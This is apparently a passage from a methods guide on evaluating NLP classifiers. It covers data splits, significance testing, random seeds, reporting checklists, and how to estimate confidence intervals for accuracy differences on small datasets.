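Researchers traditionally divide data into a training set, a development set for comparing versions of a method, and a test set for confirming the main result. Van der Goot (2021), in *We Need to Talk About train-dev-test Splits*, argues that neural networks make the development set less reliable for these comparisons. A network passes over the training data many times, and researchers usually keep the version from the pass that scores best on the development set. This makes every model's development score too optimistic, so researchers have started comparing models on the test set instead.

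Van der Goot randomly sampled 100 papers from the 2010 proceedings of ACL, the main conference on language processing, and 100 from 2020, then counted the new models that each paper evaluated on test data. Half of the 2010 papers evaluated fewer than four, compared with only a quarter of the 2020 papers. The change is large, although one person did all the counting and the count leaves out baselines and repeated seeds.

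He proposes a fourth part, the *tune split*, for choosing the best pass, so that the development set is used only for comparing versions. He tried this with two grammar parsers on nine datasets. The best settings changed on all nine datasets for one parser and on six for the other, but no difference in the final test scores was significant. A tune split therefore seems to make little difference to the final model, but it stops the choice of pass from inflating development scores. Without it, test scores were on average 0.8 and 0.9 points below development scores for the two parsers. With it, they were 0.5 and 1.4 points above, though partly because the final models also trained on the tune split.

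Over twenty random 70/30 splits, almost every post appears in a test set at least once. If the team reads A's mistakes, redesigns A and runs the same twenty splits again, it has tuned A on its test data, even if it chose the settings carefully. To avoid this, the team can set aside 100 posts for studying mistakes, or test the redesigned A on newly labelled posts.

### What papers report

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing* (Dror et al., 2018) reviews the long papers from ACL 2017 and the 2017 papers in the journal TACL.

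| | ACL 2017 | TACL 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with experiments | 180 | 33 |
| Reported a significance test | 63 | 18 |
| Reported one without naming it | 21 | 3 |
| Named an unsuitable test | 6 | 0 |
| Needed a correction for testing on several datasets | 110 | 19 |
| Made that correction | 3 | 4 |
| Used cross-validation | 23 | 5 |

So 35% of the experimental ACL papers reported a test, compared with 55% in TACL.

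Dror and colleagues include repeated random splits under cross-validation and call significance testing for them an open problem. They suggest testing each split separately and declaring a difference significant only if it holds on every split, or on a number of splits chosen in advance, after a correction for the overlap. This rule is very strict for small datasets, where a test on a single split rarely detects a real one-point lead. The corrected resampled t-test, which was already fifteen years old when they wrote, makes better use of the same splits.

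Random seeds are another weak point. In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing papers, for "random seed" and "neural network". He read the first 100 results, 85 of which were relevant papers.

| Use of seeds | Papers |
|---|---|
| Choosing the best model | 12 |
| Combining several models | 13 |
| Measuring sensitivity to the seed | 12 |
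| One fixed seed | 24 |
| Comparing methods by varying only the seed | 24 |

Bethard considers the last two uses risky, and they account for 48 of the 85 papers. A fixed seed doesn't guarantee identical results, because some software gives different answers with the same seed. It may also hide how well a method can do. He cites 2020 work by Dodge and colleagues in which simple models with tuned seeds beat the published scores of more complex ones. Varying only the seed captures only a small part of the variation in a method's results.

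His sample isn't representative, since it contains only papers that mention seeds. He suspects that most papers that don't mention seeds used a single fixed one. The objection to untuned seeds also matters less when you average scores over random splits and use a new seed for each, because that average is meant to describe a typical run.

More recent counts come from neighbouring fields, so they are only a rough guide to studies of tweets:

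- *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) found that only 32 of 83 studies with several folds or repetitions gave any measure of spread.
- *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of early papers about one class of models, found no intervals or significance tests for the main results in 12 of 27 papers. In at least seven, the researchers changed the design, metric or threshold after an evaluation.
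- *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) has better news. The share of papers giving standard deviations rose from 36.4% in 2017 to about 80% in 2022, and has stayed there.

A standard deviation is not an interval for the mean, so even the 80% figure is little help in estimating how many papers report their uncertainty correctly.

### What conference checklists ask

NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, rejects submissions that lack a completed checklist. Authors may answer "No" to a question if they give a reason, such as that error bars would take too much computation. Under the checklist guidelines, which *SLAM* (2026) reproduces, authors should explain how they calculated their error bars, whether these show a standard deviation or a standard error, and which source of variation they cover, such as the train/test split or the initialisation.

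Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, complains of "statistics creep". The 2023 version of the question asked only whether authors had reported error bars or other information about significance, and the detailed demands were added in 2024. But for repeated splits, those details are the useful part, because a ± alone doesn't show whether it covers variation across seeds or splits.

ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for the ACL conferences, asks researchers to report the size of each part of the data, the data used for tuning, and whether a score is a mean, a maximum or a single run. It suggests Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are exact intervals for a proportion such as accuracy and work for one test set. A team that applied them to all 6,000 predictions from twenty splits would count each post about six times and get a half-width of about 1.0 point instead of 2.6. Starting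 with the EMNLP 2025 conference, accepted papers include their completed checklists as appendices, so readers can look up the answers (ACL Rolling Review, *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025).

The *AAAI ICWSM Paper Checklist* (2025), from a conference on social media, also includes questions about data splits and error bars. Its example error bar measures variation from the random seed but not from the choice of test posts.

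A completed checklist doesn't guarantee a sound analysis. *LLMs Know More Than Words* (2025) answers "yes" to using appropriate statistical tests but "no" to stating the number of runs behind each result, which readers need to judge those tests. None of these checklists mentions the overlap between random splits, so a team that ignores it can still honestly answer "yes" to the question about error bars.

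The cost of more runs is also a weaker reason to omit error bars than it seems. The checklist in *An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation* (2026) has a "No" for error bars because the scores come from single runs on 480 test samples. Resampling those 480 predictions would have given an interval without new runs, though it wouldn't have covered variation between runs.

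### A results line, before and after

The team's first draft might read:

> A 81.0, B 80.0, mean of 20 splits.

A more useful version would be:

> We compared A and B on 1,000 forum posts (400 misinformation, 600 not), using the same twenty stratified random splits for both, each with 700 posts for training and 300 for testing. For each procedure, we chose among ten settings by five-fold cross-validation inside each training part. Mean accuracy was 81.0% for A and 80.0% for B. Labelling every post "not misinformation" gives 60.0%. A's lead was 1.0 point, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.2 (corrected resampled t-test, p = 0.35), so we cannot tell which is better. The splits and predictions are in the linked files.

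If there is only room for a table caption, the lead, its interval, the number of posts and the split rule matter most.

Readers need the class sizes to tell how much better 80.0% is than the score from giving every post the same label.

The rest of the paper should give the reader:

- where the posts came from, their dates, the number of authors, and which posts the team removed and why, which the REFORMS checklist from Princeton also asks for
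- how many people labelled each post and how often they agreed
- whether the splits keep authors, events or near-copies together, and how they treat time
- the settings tried for each classifier, and the posts used to choose among them
- the exact metric, including whether F1 is pooled or averaged over splits
- what any number after a ± means
- how many classifiers the team tried, including the ones it dropped, and what it decided after seeing scores

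Some fields have a longer list of details to report about the splits alone. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) found papers that described their split only by a vague reference to earlier work, or not at all. It recommends that researchers report where a split came from and how they handle users who don't appear in the training data.

### Judging a table that gives only means

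Suppose a paper reports these accuracies on 2,000 tweets, averaged over twenty random 70/30 splits, with no measure of uncertainty. H is the paper's own method. A reader can calculate the last column, which isn't in the paper.

| Classifier | Mean accuracy | Rough 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 74.1 | 1.9 |
| F | 81.5 | 1.7 |
| G | 82.3 | 1.7 |
| H | 83.0 | 1.6 |

For an average over many random splits, the usual approximation makes the mean about as uncertain as one test on the whole dataset. With N posts and an accuracy of p, the half-width in points is about

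196 × √(p × (1 − p) / N)

For a single split, N is the number of test posts instead. The formula doesn't work for macro-F1.

The next step is to find out whether the classifiers were tested on the same splits. A sentence in the methods section or a saved split file would show this. If the scores for F and G match those in earlier papers to the last digit, the researchers probably copied them.

If the splits were shared, the half-width for a lead is about 196 × √(d / N), where d is the disagreement rate. The paper doesn't give d, but 0.10 to 0.20 is a sensible guess for classifiers of similar accuracy, which makes the half-width 1.4 to 2.0 points here. H's 0.7-point lead over G is well below that. Its 1.5-point lead over F is borderline at best, and is weaker evidence still if the researchers tuned H more carefully or tried several versions of it. Its 8.9-point lead over word counts is far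 larger than the half-width, which would be only 2.4 points even with a disagreement rate of 0.30. Fine-tuned models would have to vary a great deal between training sets for chance to explain that lead.

So the results support the claim that F, G and H all beat word counts on tweets like these, but not that H is the best of the three. They can't show whether any of them would work on next year's tweets, and near-copies could have inflated every score.

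A new classifier can be compared with a published score even if that score has no interval. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) does this for 24 papers by treating each published score as exact and resampling only the new model's results on the test items. The resulting interval can be too wide or too narrow, depending on whether both classifiers were tested on the same posts. For two classifiers with 80% accuracy and 300 test posts, this method gives a half-width of about 4.5 points. If both were tested on the same posts and disagreed on 10% of them, a paired comparison would give 3.6 points. If the published score came from 300 different posts, the correct half-width would be 6.4 points.

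### When twenty training runs cost too much

The simplest way to reduce computation is to run fewer splits. The table shows the half-width of the interval for A's lead, assuming the standard deviation of the differences between A and B stays at 1.5 points.

| Splits | Training runs for A and B, without tuning | 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 20 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 6 | 5.6 |

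Ten splits take half as much compute as twenty and are almost as good. With fewer than five, the interval widens quickly, mainly because a standard deviation estimated from so few differences is very unreliable.

Tuning usually takes more compute than the final training runs, so reducing it saves more. The team can set aside 200 posts, use them to choose settings once, and never test on them. It then draws its splits from the other 800 and can add the 200 to every training part. This replaces hundreds of tuning runs with ten or so per procedure. However, the minimum half-width for a single accuracy rises from about 2.5 points to 2.8, and the result describes A with those settings, not A's whole tuning procedure.

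When there are many candidates, the team can drop the clearly weak ones early. Eve and colleagues mention *racing*, an older method that stops evaluating a candidate once it is almost certainly worse than another. The team should still report the candidates it dropped.

An evaluator can also run a large language model once to turn each post into a list of numbers, then train a small classifier on those numbers for every split. Twenty splits then take minutes. But this learning procedure differs from fine-tuning the whole model and may rank the language models differently.

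*On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) suggests basing the number of runs on how much the scores vary. The researcher adds a constant to the existing scores, resamples them, and counts how often a significance test detects the artificial improvement. If the test rarely detects it, more runs are needed. This works for independent runs, but with overlapping splits an ordinary test would make too few runs look sufficient.

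If the team can train A and B only once each, it should use the largest test part it can spare and apply McNemar's test or the paired bootstrap to the saved predictions. The result then applies only to those two trained classifiers.
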